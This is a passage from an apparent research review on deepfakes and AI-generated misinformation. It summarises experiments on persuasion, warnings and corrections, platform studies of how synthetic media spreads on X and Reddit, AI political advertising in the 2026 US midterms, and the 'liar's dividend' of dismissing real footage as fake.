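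There is little evidence on deliberate targeting. *Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes?*, published in 2020, tested a homemade deepfake meant to discredit a politician. Tailoring it to a chosen audience strengthened its effect only in a small subgroup. None of these experiments measured whether a local version makes viewers feel more at risk. Researchers could test that by giving residents of one city the same warning from doctors with local and distant accents, then asking how likely they think the contaminant is to harm them.

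### Influence after a warning or correction

People can recognise a deepfake and still be influenced by it. Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people, in which some participants read beforehand that the video was a deepfake. The first two used the bribe confession, and the third used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer admitting to eating meat.

The second experiment is the clearest test because it included a version of the bribe video in which noise covered the incriminating words. Viewers rated guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty). The average rating was −0.29 for the noise version, 2.14 for the deepfake without a warning, and 0.62 for the deepfake with one. The warning therefore removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect. The remaining 0.91-point difference from the noise version is unlikely to be due to chance (d = 0.60,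 confidence interval 0.14 to 1.05).

Some participants ignored the warning, but the video also influenced many who believed it. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who were warned said that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 (54%) still used its content to conclude that the man was guilty. The proportion was similar in the other two experiments (45% and 50%).

This response isn't necessarily irrational. Some people who accepted the warning apparently answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was fake. Someone who thinks a confession is probably fake still has some reason to suspect guilt, because it might be real. The official was also fictional, so participants may have treated the confession as part of a story in which he was guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out effects of this framing.

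Spearing and colleagues confirmed the main result in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people. A warning made viewers less convinced that Whittaker was guilty, but they remained more convinced than people who had seen no video. The warning had a larger effect when the witness was a respected doctor than when the witness was discredited, perhaps because the doctor's accusation had more influence to begin with. Even a warning combined with the fraud convictions removed only about half of the effect of the doctor's unlabelled video.

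The researchers suggest that people keep relying on a false accusation when they have no other explanation for an event. Someone had still been driving when the crash happened, and the video gave viewers only one suspect. Someone with unexplained kidney trouble could keep relying on a false health warning for the same reason. If so, a correction might work better if it included other possible causes of the symptoms.

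Correcting a video after people have watched it can also leave some of its effects in place. Petrova reports that in the Pelosi and Buma experiments, fact-checks made people even less likely to believe the videos but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, but not because of the corrections. A follow-up to *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* with 300 people found no measurable lasting change in participants' beliefs or memories after the deception was explained to them. An effect that lasts a few days could still matter if an election is the next day or a viewer orders a filter that night.

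None of these experiments tested a label on a threat appeal. Labels might be less effective there, because a cautious viewer may buy the filter even if she doubts the doctor.

Few of the experiments included questions about sharing either. Clark and Lewandowsky cite one study in which labels on AI-generated content reduced belief but had little effect on how likely people said they were to engage with it. They also cite research in which general lessons about misleading media reduced intentions to share deepfakes, at least among people who were less inclined to believe misleading claims. Neither result shows whether a copied face makes a warning spread further than the same words in text.

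### A deepfake that corrects false claims

A deepfake can also steer people towards the truth, even when they know it is fake. In *Fighting fake news with fake faces*, Lu tested "deepfake self-debunking", in which a deepfake shows the source of a false claim taking it back. Each of the 1,346 participants watched either a deepfake of Donald Trump retracting his false claims about wind energy or a real video of him talking about government spending. There were three versions of the deepfake, in which he retracted the claims seriously, with gentle humour or with cutting satire.

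In *Funny deepfake videos can reduce misinformation beliefs*, Scherer reports that all three deepfakes reduced false beliefs about wind energy compared with the real video, although nearly 80% of participants recognised that they were fake. Among people who liked Trump, the gently humorous version worked best.

This result is easier to justify than the reaction to the fake confession, because a correction can be accurate whoever appears to deliver it, while a confession that nobody made is no evidence of guilt. The copied face's contribution is unknown, because no group received the same correction as text or from an ordinary presenter. A health agency could try the method on the tap-water video by having the fake doctor explain that the water is safe. The agency would need the consent of anyone whose face it copied. If the clip lost its label as people reposted it, viewers might not know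 which of the doctor's two statements to believe.

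## How far deepfakes spread on real platforms

Researchers measure how far deepfakes spread by counting the views, likes and reposts of AI-generated posts on real platforms, since experiments can show whether a deepfake persuades the people who watch it but not how many would come across it in a feed. On X, misleading AI posts have spread somewhat further than other misleading posts. During the 2025 Canadian election, however, AI images reached far fewer people than real ones. These findings can both be true because the studies compared AI posts with different kinds of content.

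### Misleading posts on X

Users on X can write corrections to misleading posts, called Community Notes. X shows a note only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) collected 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 that had received a note rated helpful. They used Gemma 3, a Google language model, to identify the posts whose notes mentioned AI-generated content, and found 6,024, or 7.3% of the total.

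The 6,024 posts include AI-generated text, images and audio as well as video. About a third contain a video and just over half an image, so the results apply more to AI-generated misinformation in general than to deepfake video.

AI posts did better than the other misleading posts on every measure. Differences in subject, format or author could explain part of the gap, so Drolsbach and colleagues adjusted for these with a negative binomial model.

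| Measure | Difference for AI posts, unadjusted | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | +16.9% | +15.9% |
| Likes | +47.8% | +19.3% |
| Views | +40.2% | +12.3% |

The accounts behind the AI posts had about 596,000 followers on average, compared with 882,000 for the others, so a larger following doesn't explain the gap.

With R at 0.6, a 6% rise in R would produce the 15.9% rise in reposts, and viewers may not have been more inclined to repost AI posts. In the unadjusted figures, views rose more than reposts, and AI posts got about 17% fewer reposts per view (1.169 ÷ 1.402) and about 5% more likes. After adjustment, reposts per view were roughly equal. The advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how many people saw the posts, which X's ranking system influences.

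The adjustment also removes one way in which AI could help a post spread. Posts with a video got 45.9% more reposts than posts without pictures or video, whether or not AI was involved. If the associations with video and AI were both causal, turning a written falsehood into an AI video would increase its reposts by about 69% (1.459 × 1.159 ≈ 1.69). But people may be more likely to make videos about subjects that would have spread anyway.

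Gemma 3 also labelled the content of every post. Three trained coders compared pairs of posts to check the labels, and their judgements matched the model's in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the label.

| Label | AI posts | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| About entertainment | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| About politics | 38.8% | 46.9% |
| About health | 3.8% | 11.2% |
| Positive in tone | 12.4% | 10.1% |
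| Negative in tone | 60.6% | 72.3% |
| Low believability | 76.8% | 61.5% |
| Low potential for harm | 38.1% | 27.6% |

AI posts were more entertaining, a little more positive and less believable than other misinformation, but most were still negative, and politics was still their most common subject.

### Which posts go viral

Averages are a poor guide to the few posts that reach very large audiences. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, studied those posts with CONVEX, a dataset of 66,135 image entries and 86,131 video entries that runs up to January 2026. Each entry pairs a post on X with a Community Note written about it. Unlike Drolsbach and colleagues, they included notes that X never displayed.

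The researchers used keywords and Gemma 3 to sort the posts into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated media. They manually checked 100 videos labelled as AI-generated and agreed with 87 of the labels.

CONVEX counts a post as viral if its likes, reposts and replies add up to more than those of 99% of posts in the same format that month. Chrysidis and colleagues then calculated a virality share for each category:

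Virality share = category's share of viral posts ÷ category's share of all posts

A value of 1 means that a category's share of viral videos equals its share of all videos. AI-generated videos averaged 1.25, so an AI video had about a 1.25% chance of reaching the top 1%. AI videos made up 12.8% of all video entries, so they would make up about 16% of the viral ones (12.8% × 1.25).

| Type of video | Share of all entries | Virality share | Approximate share of viral entries |
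|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 75.6% | 0.97 | 73% |
| AI-generated | 12.8% | 1.25 | 16% |
| Edited | 9.3% | 1.13 | 11% |

The last column is approximate because the virality shares are averages of monthly values. Even so, real footage with a false description clearly remained the most common kind of viral misleading video, outnumbering AI video by more than four to one. AI-generated images had a larger advantage than videos, with a virality share of 1.56.

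The advantage for video is based on few posts. CONVEX has roughly 3,000 video entries a month, so about 30 count as viral. If AI videos went viral in proportion to their numbers, about four of the 30 would be AI-generated, and a virality share of 1.25 raises that to about five. The excess appeared in most months, so it is probably not due to chance, but one or two popular clips can change a month's figure a lot.

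#### Likes without reposts

Chrysidis and colleagues also examined how people reacted to the posts. They took the logarithm of each post's likes, reposts and replies, expressed each as the number of standard deviations above or below that month's average, and combined them:

Engagement index = reposts + replies − 2 × likes

Suppose the tap-water deepfake scores 1.5 for likes, 1.0 for reposts and 0.5 for replies. Its index is 1.0 + 0.5 − (2 × 1.5) = −1.5. A miscaptioned clip of brown water scores 1.0 for likes, 1.0 for reposts and 1.5 for replies, so its index is 1.0 + 1.5 − (2 × 1.0) = 0.5. People reposted both equally often, but the deepfake has the lower index because it scores higher for likes and lower for replies.

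AI posts had a lower typical index than miscaptioned posts, for both images and videos. Chrysidis and colleagues conclude that AI posts attract passive approval while miscaptioned posts provoke discussion. But perhaps reposts shouldn't count as discussion. Li and Gao grouped them with likes in their study of X's ranking because both take a single click.

Posts in Drolsbach and colleagues' data had about seven likes for every repost, so likes usually make up most of the total that CONVEX uses to define "viral". An AI video can therefore reach the top 1% without many people passing it on.

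CONVEX doesn't independently confirm the earlier result, because both datasets come from Community Notes and they overlap for two years.

### AI images in the 2025 Canadian election

In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) collected 187,778 election posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, without selecting for misleading posts. A detector they had trained flagged 5.9% of the images as AI-generated. The rate was 7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky.

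In tests on images from the same platforms, the detector caught 77.9% of AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 0.8% of real ones. If p is the true share of AI images and the same error rates applied to the whole collection, then

0.779p + 0.008(1 − p) = 0.059

which gives a p of about 6.6%. About one flagged image in eight would actually be real. Livernoche and colleagues call everything the detector flagged a deepfake, but nearly half of these images were harmless political memes or had nothing to do with politics. Many of the non-political ones were ordinary pictures with an edited logo or an overlay.

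AI images made up 7.9% of the image posts on X but received only 0.5% of the views, so the average AI image got about a seventeenth as many views as the average real one. AI images also tended to get fewer views across the whole range of posts, whether the accounts leaned left or right, so a few very popular news photographs can't fully explain the gap. Images that the researchers considered politically harmful received 0.1% of all views.

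A second AI model sorted the flagged images into seven categories by their apparent purpose. One category, "fabricated", covered images that imitated news photographs or other realistic scenes. These were less common, but they got more views than most of the political categories, such as defamatory and hateful images. Only harmless political images and non-political ones got more views.

The fabricated images most resemble the tap-water video, so the results for them are more relevant to it than the average for all AI images. These results don't establish that realism attracted the viewers, since the accounts that posted realistic scenes may also have had more followers. The study covers six days and doesn't include video.

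### Why the results seem to conflict

Drolsbach and colleagues compared misleading AI posts with other misleading posts. Livernoche and colleagues compared AI images with all other images about the election, including photographs from broadcasters and politicians with large followings. Their study did not adjust view counts for the number of followers, and most of the accounts that posted many AI images had modest audiences. An AI image could easily do better than a typical false post and worse than a party leader's photograph.

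The other cause is selection. A post enters a Community Notes dataset only if somebody sees it and thinks it worth correcting, which is more likely when the post is popular. An AI joke that 50 people saw would probably be missing. The posts in Drolsbach and colleagues' data averaged about 2 million views (168 billion views ÷ 82,076 posts), nearly 1,000 times the average of 2,108 that Li and Gao found for posts about the 2024 US election.

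Selection alone can reverse a result. Suppose, for example, that people post 1,000 misleading AI videos and 1,000 other misleading videos, and that only widely seen videos get a note.

| | AI videos | Other misleading videos |
|---|---|---|
| Videos with 100 views each | 980 | 950 |
| Widely seen videos | 20 | 50 |
| Views of each widely seen video | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Average views, videos with a note | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |
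| Average views, all videos | 20,098 | 40,095 |

A study of Community Notes would find that AI videos got 25% more views than other videos, but a study of every video would find that they got about half as many. Both results would be correct because the studies would cover different sets of videos.

Note writers might also be less interested in AI posts than in equally popular misleading posts of other kinds. If they correct an obscure clip of a real war but ignore an obscure AI clip of a dancing politician, the AI posts that get a note will be unusually popular. AI posts in CONVEX took longer to get their first note, which is consistent with lower interest but could also mean that people took longer to recognise them as fakes.

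To settle the matter, researchers would have to take a random sample of all posts, identify the misleading ones, including those without a note, and compare the AI posts with the rest. The sample would have to be very large because few of the posts in it would be misleading AI videos.

### Reposts on Reddit

Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025), in *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, report a much larger advantage for AI misinformation on Reddit. They collected 5,660 posts from five forums, including r/politics, r/conspiracy and r/deepfakes. They grouped posts into 1,804 cascades, mainly by finding posts that used the same image file or linked back to an earlier post. They used one classifier to label posts as misinformation and another to label images as AI-generated.

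| Label | Average upvotes per post | Average posts per cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6,321 | 2.3 |
| AI image only | 1,809 | 5.1 |
| Misinformation only | 35,567 | 2.6 |
| Both | 22,991 | 27.0 |

AI misinformation spread in cascades about ten times as large as those of other misinformation, although its individual posts got fewer upvotes. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that the combination of AI and misinformation produces exceptionally viral cascades.

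The misinformation labels are open to doubt. The classifier agreed with human reviewers on only 79.5% of 100 post titles, and Chauhan and colleagues don't explain how they labelled a cascade whose posts had different labels. If one flagged post was enough, larger cascades would be more likely to be labelled misinformation by mistake, simply because they contain more posts. With a classifier that wrongly flags 10% of posts, a two-post cascade has a 19% chance of at least one false flag, while a 27-post cascade has a 94% chance.

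The shape of the cascades is even less certain. Cascades with both labels had an average structural virality of 7.14, which suggests long chains of people, but much of that figure comes from the method. When a post had no link to an earlier one, the researchers attached it to the most recent earlier post in the cascade, so 26 people who independently found the same picture would look like a chain of 27. In all four groups, the average depth is exactly one less than the average size, as it would be if every cascade were a single chain.

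Cascades with both labels took an average of 58 days to get their first repost and lasted about 19 months, which doesn't resemble the timing of an urgent warning either. Some may consist of people reusing an old picture to make new arguments.

### Do believable falsehoods spread further?

If people share a warning because they believe it, a convincing deepfake should spread further than a clumsy one. Two studies with some of the same researchers had opposite results on whether it does.

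*Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) analysed 13,732 misleading tweets from January 2021 to February 2022, using notes from Birdwatch, the pilot version of Community Notes. Note writers ticked one box if they thought people would easily believe the tweet and another if they thought it could cause considerable harm. After adjustment for the author's audience and the tweet's tone, tweets marked believable got about 217% more retweets than others, and tweets marked harmful got about 41% fewer.

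In the 2025 paper, misleading posts of medium believability got fewer reposts, likes and views than posts of low believability. Highly believable posts also got fewer likes and views. The result for harm also changed. More harmful posts got more reposts but fewer likes and views.

The two papers probably measured different things. Note writers called 94.2% of the Birdwatch tweets believable, while Gemma 3 put most posts in the later sample in its lowest category. Gemma 3 also had the information that every post had been flagged as misleading, which may have lowered its ratings. The note writers had a different bias, because someone who sees that 50,000 people have retweeted a falsehood may conclude that people find it easy to believe. The believable rating would then be a result of the retweets.

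A small check only partly supports the note writers' judgements. Seven people rated 150 of the tweets without seeing the boxes, and on average gave the "believable" ones 3.61 out of 5 and the others 3.25. That gap is real but modest for a label associated with a threefold difference in retweets.

Neither paper settles whether a more realistic tap-water video would spread further. Believability depends on the claim as well as the picture, so a blurry video of a burst pipe is more believable than a flawless video of a talking dog. People also share things they don't believe, especially jokes. An experiment could test this by keeping the doctor's words the same, varying only the quality of the deepfake, and counting the reshares.

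### Fake disaster footage in 2026

Disaster videos are closer to a threat appeal than most of the AI posts in these datasets. In *AI's latest problem is deepfake disaster content for farming engagement*, Vargas (2026) reports that AI-generated and recycled videos of disasters in Venezuela and China circulated on social media in July 2026, and attributes them to people seeking views and reactions. This mix fits CONVEX, since anyone who wants flood footage can generate it or reuse an old clip with a new caption.

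Vargas warns that such footage can spread faster than reliable information. A fair test would compare the hourly views of fake and genuine videos of the same disaster. Fake footage has a head start because its makers don't need to reach the scene, but genuine footage may catch up once news organisations publish it.

People in the affected city see a video of a collapsing building as a warning, while people on another continent see it as a spectacle. The video offers neither group a remedy. View counts that don't separate local viewers from distant ones can't show how many viewers feared for their own safety.

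### AI advertisements in the US midterms

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections could pay to show their AI videos instead of relying on people to share them. A campaign can buy a million views directly, while it would take 4,000 posts like the tap-water video, at the 250 views each calculated earlier, to reach the same number. If resharing of the advertisement then has an R of only 0.2, it adds another 250,000 views. For an advertisement on broadcast television, resharing adds almost nothing.

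#### Spending

The best count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University that tracks political advertising. By May, the group had identified 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, with estimated spending of about $20 million, according to its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). By early September, the same report says, it had identified 164, with estimated spending of just under $80 million. By 11 October it had found 220, with more than $137 million spent on them, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Spending on such ads in the 2024 campaigns was less than $50,000.

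After the election, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. Rogelberg reports that Travis Ridout, a director of the Wesleyan project, attributes the imbalance to Republicans' more favourable view of AI.

The total is still small compared with all campaign advertising. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, cites an October estimate of more than $10 billion for the latter, which would put the AI share below 2%.

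These figures include advertisements that used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, as well as ones that put invented scenes around a real candidate's face, so they don't measure spending on deepfakes alone. The totals are also an undercount, because the researchers found advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, all of which can miss skilful AI use.

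#### Disclosure

No federal law regulates AI in political advertisements, but more than 30 states had passed rules on it by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a legal guide. The most common type of rule requires a clear label on deepfakes.

The Wesleyan Media Project found that 69% of the advertisements it had identified by September carried no such label. These accounted for 78% of the spending, an average of about $550,000 per advertisement, compared with about $350,000 for each labelled one. The true share without a label may be higher, because the researchers searched for disclaimers and so were more likely to find advertisements that had them. An unlabelled advertisement didn't necessarily break the law, since state rules differ and many apply only to deepfakes.

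Viewers may also scroll past a video before its label appears. In the Texas Senate race, Republican Ken Paxton's campaign released a video that showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God creates six genders. A notice that AI had generated some of the video appeared at the bottom of the screen after 20 seconds, according to Dale Leal, so anyone who had left by then would have missed it. Michigan Public reported that research suggests voters typically don't notice disclaimers in advertisements anyway.

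The Paxton video is also hard to classify. Dale Leal writes that it puts remarks Talarico really made in an invented setting, while Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated. By the end, Talarico is drawing a crayon picture of himself wearing a crown, a scene few viewers would mistake for real footage. But a viewer could recognise the scene as a joke and still come away with a false idea of what he had said.

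#### Effect on voters

Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, describes Talarico as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the 2026 midterms. Paxton lost, and Talarico became the first Democrat Texas has elected to the Senate since 1988. Democrats also won both chambers of Congress, according to McFall (2026), in *The 5 worst campaigns of the 2026 midterms*.

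The advertisements did not win the election for the party that used them most, but the results can't show whether the advertisements changed any votes. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and Republicans might have done better or worse with conventional advertisements. An effect of one percentage point would be impossible to distinguish from the many other differences between races.

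Researchers quoted before the vote thought the videos could either work or backfire. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University suggested that Paxton risked a backlash from voters who distrust AI and might have done better simply to quote Talarico. Cailin O'Connor of the University of California, Irvine, said that a synthetic advertisement can still affect people emotionally even when they recognise it as synthetic. The experiments with deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma support O'Connor's point, since they damaged the politicians' reputations even among people who doubted the videos.

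A campaign could measure the effect of AI by showing an AI advertisement in some randomly chosen television markets and a conventional advertisement making the same accusation in others, then comparing polls or votes. Without the conventional advertisement, the campaign could not separate the effect of AI from the effect of the accusation.

The campaign may have had aims besides persuading undecided voters. Rahmanan (2026), in *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever*, argues that campaigns increasingly borrow from internet memes, and that getting people to watch and share an advertisement may now matter as much as changing their minds. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that such videos mainly spread among influencers who already support the candidate, which could bring in followers and donations without winning votes. If so, paid television placement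 replaced only part of the resharing, and the campaign still relied on supporters to share its advertising online.

### Entertainment and warnings

None of these studies coded posts for threat or efficacy, and their labels for tone and harm are poor substitutes. A negative post may mock somebody without warning of anything. A harmful post may be the opposite of a threat appeal, such as one claiming that a dangerous infection is harmless. So the finding that harmful posts got fewer retweets on Birdwatch doesn't show that warnings also got fewer.

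Warnings like the tap-water video appear to be a small part of AI misinformation on X. In Drolsbach and colleagues' sample, 3.8% of the AI posts, or about 229, concerned health. Only about 2.6% of all misleading health posts involved AI. These figures don't cover threat appeals about other subjects, such as war, crime or elections.

Some of the most widely seen AI video is not meant to look real. Chowdhury and Chang (2026), in *The 2026 World Cup, Anime Edition*, collected 2,021 Instagram posts that turned footballers such as Kylian Mbappé and Lionel Messi into anime characters. The posts had about 490 million views, an average of about 240,000 each. All 100 videos in a random check were AI-generated. These videos are synthetic media but not deepfakes, and they illustrate how AI video can attract a large audience without deceiving or frightening anyone.

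Chowdhury and Chang also cite a study of Instagram images about the 2024 US presidential election, in which meme format predicted engagement more strongly than AI generation did, and combining the two was associated with even more engagement. The extra likes for AI posts on X could also come partly from humour or format, which the broad topic and tone labels would capture only roughly. In that case, the 15.9% advantage in reposts would not carry over to a doctor giving a serious warning about kidneys.

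Entertainment and threat can overlap, however. Rahmanan describes AI videos from the Republican candidate for governor of New York, Bruce Blakeman, in which Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani garden together while plotting to raise New Yorkers' costs. The scene is absurd, but its message is that a harm is coming and will reach voters. An older and much darker example is "Daisy", the 1964 advertisement for Lyndon Johnson that his campaign paid to show only once. In it, a little girl picks petals off a flower before a nuclear explosion. The advertisement implied that electing Barry Goldwater could bring annihilation, and that any voter could help prevent it by voting for Johnson.

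CONVEX could provide a first test, because the dataset is public. Researchers could code its posts for threat and efficacy cues, as others have done for written health messages, and add an interaction between AI and threat to the negative binomial model:

ln(expected reposts) = a + b₁ × AI + b₂ × threat cue + b₃ × (AI × threat cue) + controls

Here b₁ measures the repost advantage of AI posts over other posts when there is no threat cue, and b₃ measures how that advantage changes when there is one. If b₃ were 0.2, the ratio of AI posts' reposts to other posts' reposts would be 22% higher with a threat cue than without one. A matching pair of terms would cover efficacy.

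The main obstacle would be a shortage of usable posts. CONVEX has about 21,800 AI-generated entries. If 3.8% of them concern health, as in Drolsbach and colleagues' sample, that leaves about 830. If 2.8% of those contained a severity cue, as in the Weibo posts about cancer prevention, researchers would have only about 23 posts to study. They would have to include warnings on other subjects or search directly for AI-generated health warnings.

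## What public warnings about deepfakes do to belief and trust

A warning that any video may be fake is a threat appeal, in which the harm is falling for a fake and everyone who watches videos is susceptible. News coverage of deepfakes often takes this form. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found 11,700 articles that mentioned deepfakes on the five most popular American news websites, and 62.5% of them contained a word such as "threat", "danger" or "risk".

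Such a warning could offer efficacy by, for example, telling viewers of the tap-water video to check whether the doctor's hospital lists him on its website. The EPPM predicts that people who believe this check works and feel able to do it will turn to danger control and verify the video. If the warning says only that computers can now imitate anybody, the model predicts fear control, in which people might avoid the news, deny that they could be fooled or dismiss the warning as hype.

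Viewers might also stop believing videos altogether, which is harder to classify. Someone who disbelieves every video can't fall for a fake one, and disbelief takes no skill. Blanket distrust could therefore be a form of danger control, with a remedy that viewers come up with themselves. But they also reject true videos, including a real notice from the water company.

To tell better judgement from mere doubt, researchers need to show people both real and fake videos and calculate

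Discernment = share of fake videos judged fake − share of real videos judged fake

Suppose viewers reject 40% of fakes and 20% of real videos, so their discernment, the difference between the two rates, is 20 percentage points. If a warning raises the rates to 55% and 35%, viewers catch more fakes, but their discernment is still 20 points. If it raises only the rejection rate for fakes to 55%, discernment rises to 35 points.

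### A warning with no way to check

Ternovski and colleagues tested a warning that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes, and that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. The warning offered no efficacy information because it didn't explain how to recognise or check a deepfake.

In their first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an invented politician propose requiring doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Some saw the real recording of an actor and others saw a face-swapped version, and each version was shown either with or without the warning above it. Participants then rated from −3 to 3 how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video. The difference between these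 effects could be due to chance, so the experiment gave no evidence that the warning helped people tell real videos from deepfakes.

The second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The 1,925 participants all knew his party, so the clip might have surprised them. The table shows how the warning changed their answers and those of people who saw the deepfake in the first experiment.

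| Video | Warning | Agreed it was a deepfake | Unsure | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the invented politician | No | 24.2% | 32.1% | 43.7% |
| Deepfake of the invented politician | Yes | 35.4% | 38.9% | 25.7% |
| Real clip of Romney | No | 24.2% | 45.9% | 29.9% |
| Real clip of Romney | Yes | 34.6% | 40.6% | 24.8% |

The warning also reduced what people learned. The share who said Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion fell by 14.1 percentage points, although he had just said so on screen.

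These results fit the prediction for a threat without efficacy, but they don't establish that the missing efficacy caused the distrust. Ternovski and colleagues did not test a warning that included a way to check videos, or measure fear or perceived efficacy. The warning also appeared directly above the video, so viewers could reasonably have taken it as a hint about that clip. A news report seen a week earlier might have much less effect, and repeated reports might have more.

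Mistaken distrust can do serious harm. Ternovski and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which police accused a woman of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye", but forensic experts later found no evidence of manipulation in the video.

People with fewer ways to check a video may be especially prone to reject real ones. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), a study of deepfake detection across hearing abilities, deaf participants rejected one in three real clips. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants together rejected real clips substantially more often than hearing participants did. Before the study, they also believed manipulated media were more common than hearing participants did. A high perceived threat and a limited ability to check the sound could both explain the higher rejection rate. The researchers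 worry that such distrust could lead people to doubt real medical instructions given by video, though they did not observe this.

### Calling a real speech a deepfake

A false accusation against one video can have a similar effect. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch people a real video of Frans Timmermans promoting the European Union's Green Deal climate programme. Some then read a fabricated fact-check. One version said the video contained inaccurate claims, and another said it was a deepfake made by the climate lobby.

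The fact-check made the video less credible by about the same amount whether it called the video inaccurate or a deepfake, even though people found the deepfake accusation less believable. In a pretest with 108 people, the video's credibility was 4.37 out of 7 without a fact-check, 3.84 after the accusation of inaccuracy and 3.78 after the deepfake accusation.

The effect was still present three days later. Support for the Green Deal did not change significantly, perhaps because people already had firm views on climate policy. The accusations lowered credibility most among people who considered climate change urgent, which Hameleers and Marquart had not expected. They suggest that these people cared more about accuracy and so took the supposed correction more seriously.

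Chance differences between the groups may account for part of the apparent effect. Three groups first rated the video before reading any accusation, so their ratings should have been about equal, but two of the groups differed significantly.

### The liar's dividend

Public awareness of deepfakes can help people who have something to hide, because they can dismiss authentic evidence as a deepfake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the liar's dividend. If a real recording showed a water company's director admitting to contamination, he could say AI had made it.

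Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some then read an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story or video fake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. The table compares support for the politician after each claim with support after no response.

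| Evidence of the scandal | The politician's claim | Change in support (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Text, four experiments combined | It's hard to know what is true | +0.17 |
| Text, four experiments combined | Opponents are behind this | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | Either claim | No significant change |
| Video, November 2022 | It's hard to know what is true | No significant change |
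| Video, November 2022 | Opponents are behind this | +0.14 |

The dividend was clear for text but appeared in only one of four tests with video. By the later experiment, the share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. But the midterm elections had also just taken place, which may have made voters more receptive to attacks on the other party, and the participants came from a different survey platform.

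The text results may have little to do with modern fears about misinformation. In another experiment, politicians who called the story fake got more support than those who apologised (by 0.10 standard deviations), but not significantly more than those who simply denied it, which politicians could do long before deepfakes existed.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a much larger effect for video. They showed 182 people in Germany real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read the apology. The deepfake group also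 thought it more likely that the video had been manipulated.

This doesn't contradict the earlier video results, because Grohmann and colleagues compared the deepfake claim with an apology, which confirms that the politician did something wrong, rather than with silence, which leaves the matter open. Without a group that read no response, they can't show how much the claim helped and how much the apology hurt. They attribute only about a sixth of the advantage (0.20 of 1.22 points) to greater doubt about the video. The participants also didn't know the politicians and couldn't vote for them, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an election.

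The two research teams found only one case in which a false claim of fakery reduced general trust in the media compared with the alternatives. In Schiff and colleagues' experiment with apologies, trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the claim than after an apology. The apology may have raised trust by confirming that the journalists were right.

#### How the dividend depends on expectations

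*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as an inference about how likely a recording is to be real. It also considers digital signatures that a faker can't forge. In a simple version of this calculation, f is the share of damaging recordings that voters believe are fake, and s is the share of real recordings that carry a signature. For a real recording without one,

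Liar's dividend = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − s)]

If voters think that 10% of damaging recordings are fake and nobody uses signatures, the dividend is 10%. An alarming news report that raises their estimate to 30% also raises the dividend to 30%. Signatures remove the dividend for signed recordings but increase it for the rest. If 90% of real recordings are signed and voters still expect 10% of all recordings to be fake, the dividend for an unsigned one is 53%. Voters would then be less likely to believe a water company employee who secretly recorded the director on an old phone that can't sign recordings.

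Real voters may not reason this way. In the video experiments by Schiff and colleagues, telling people that it is hard to know what is true didn't help the politician.

#### How often people dismiss real footage

Outside experiments, the best available figure comes from WITNESS, a human rights organisation whose Deepfakes Rapid Response Force gives journalists and fact-checkers access to forensic experts. About a third of the cases they submit involve authentic media wrongly called AI-generated, according to WITNESS's *Public Comment to OSB on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026). In one case, a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana claimed that a real recording of his campaign speech was doctored. In another, many people online dismissed a real video of Benjamin Netanyahu in a coffee shop as a deepfake.

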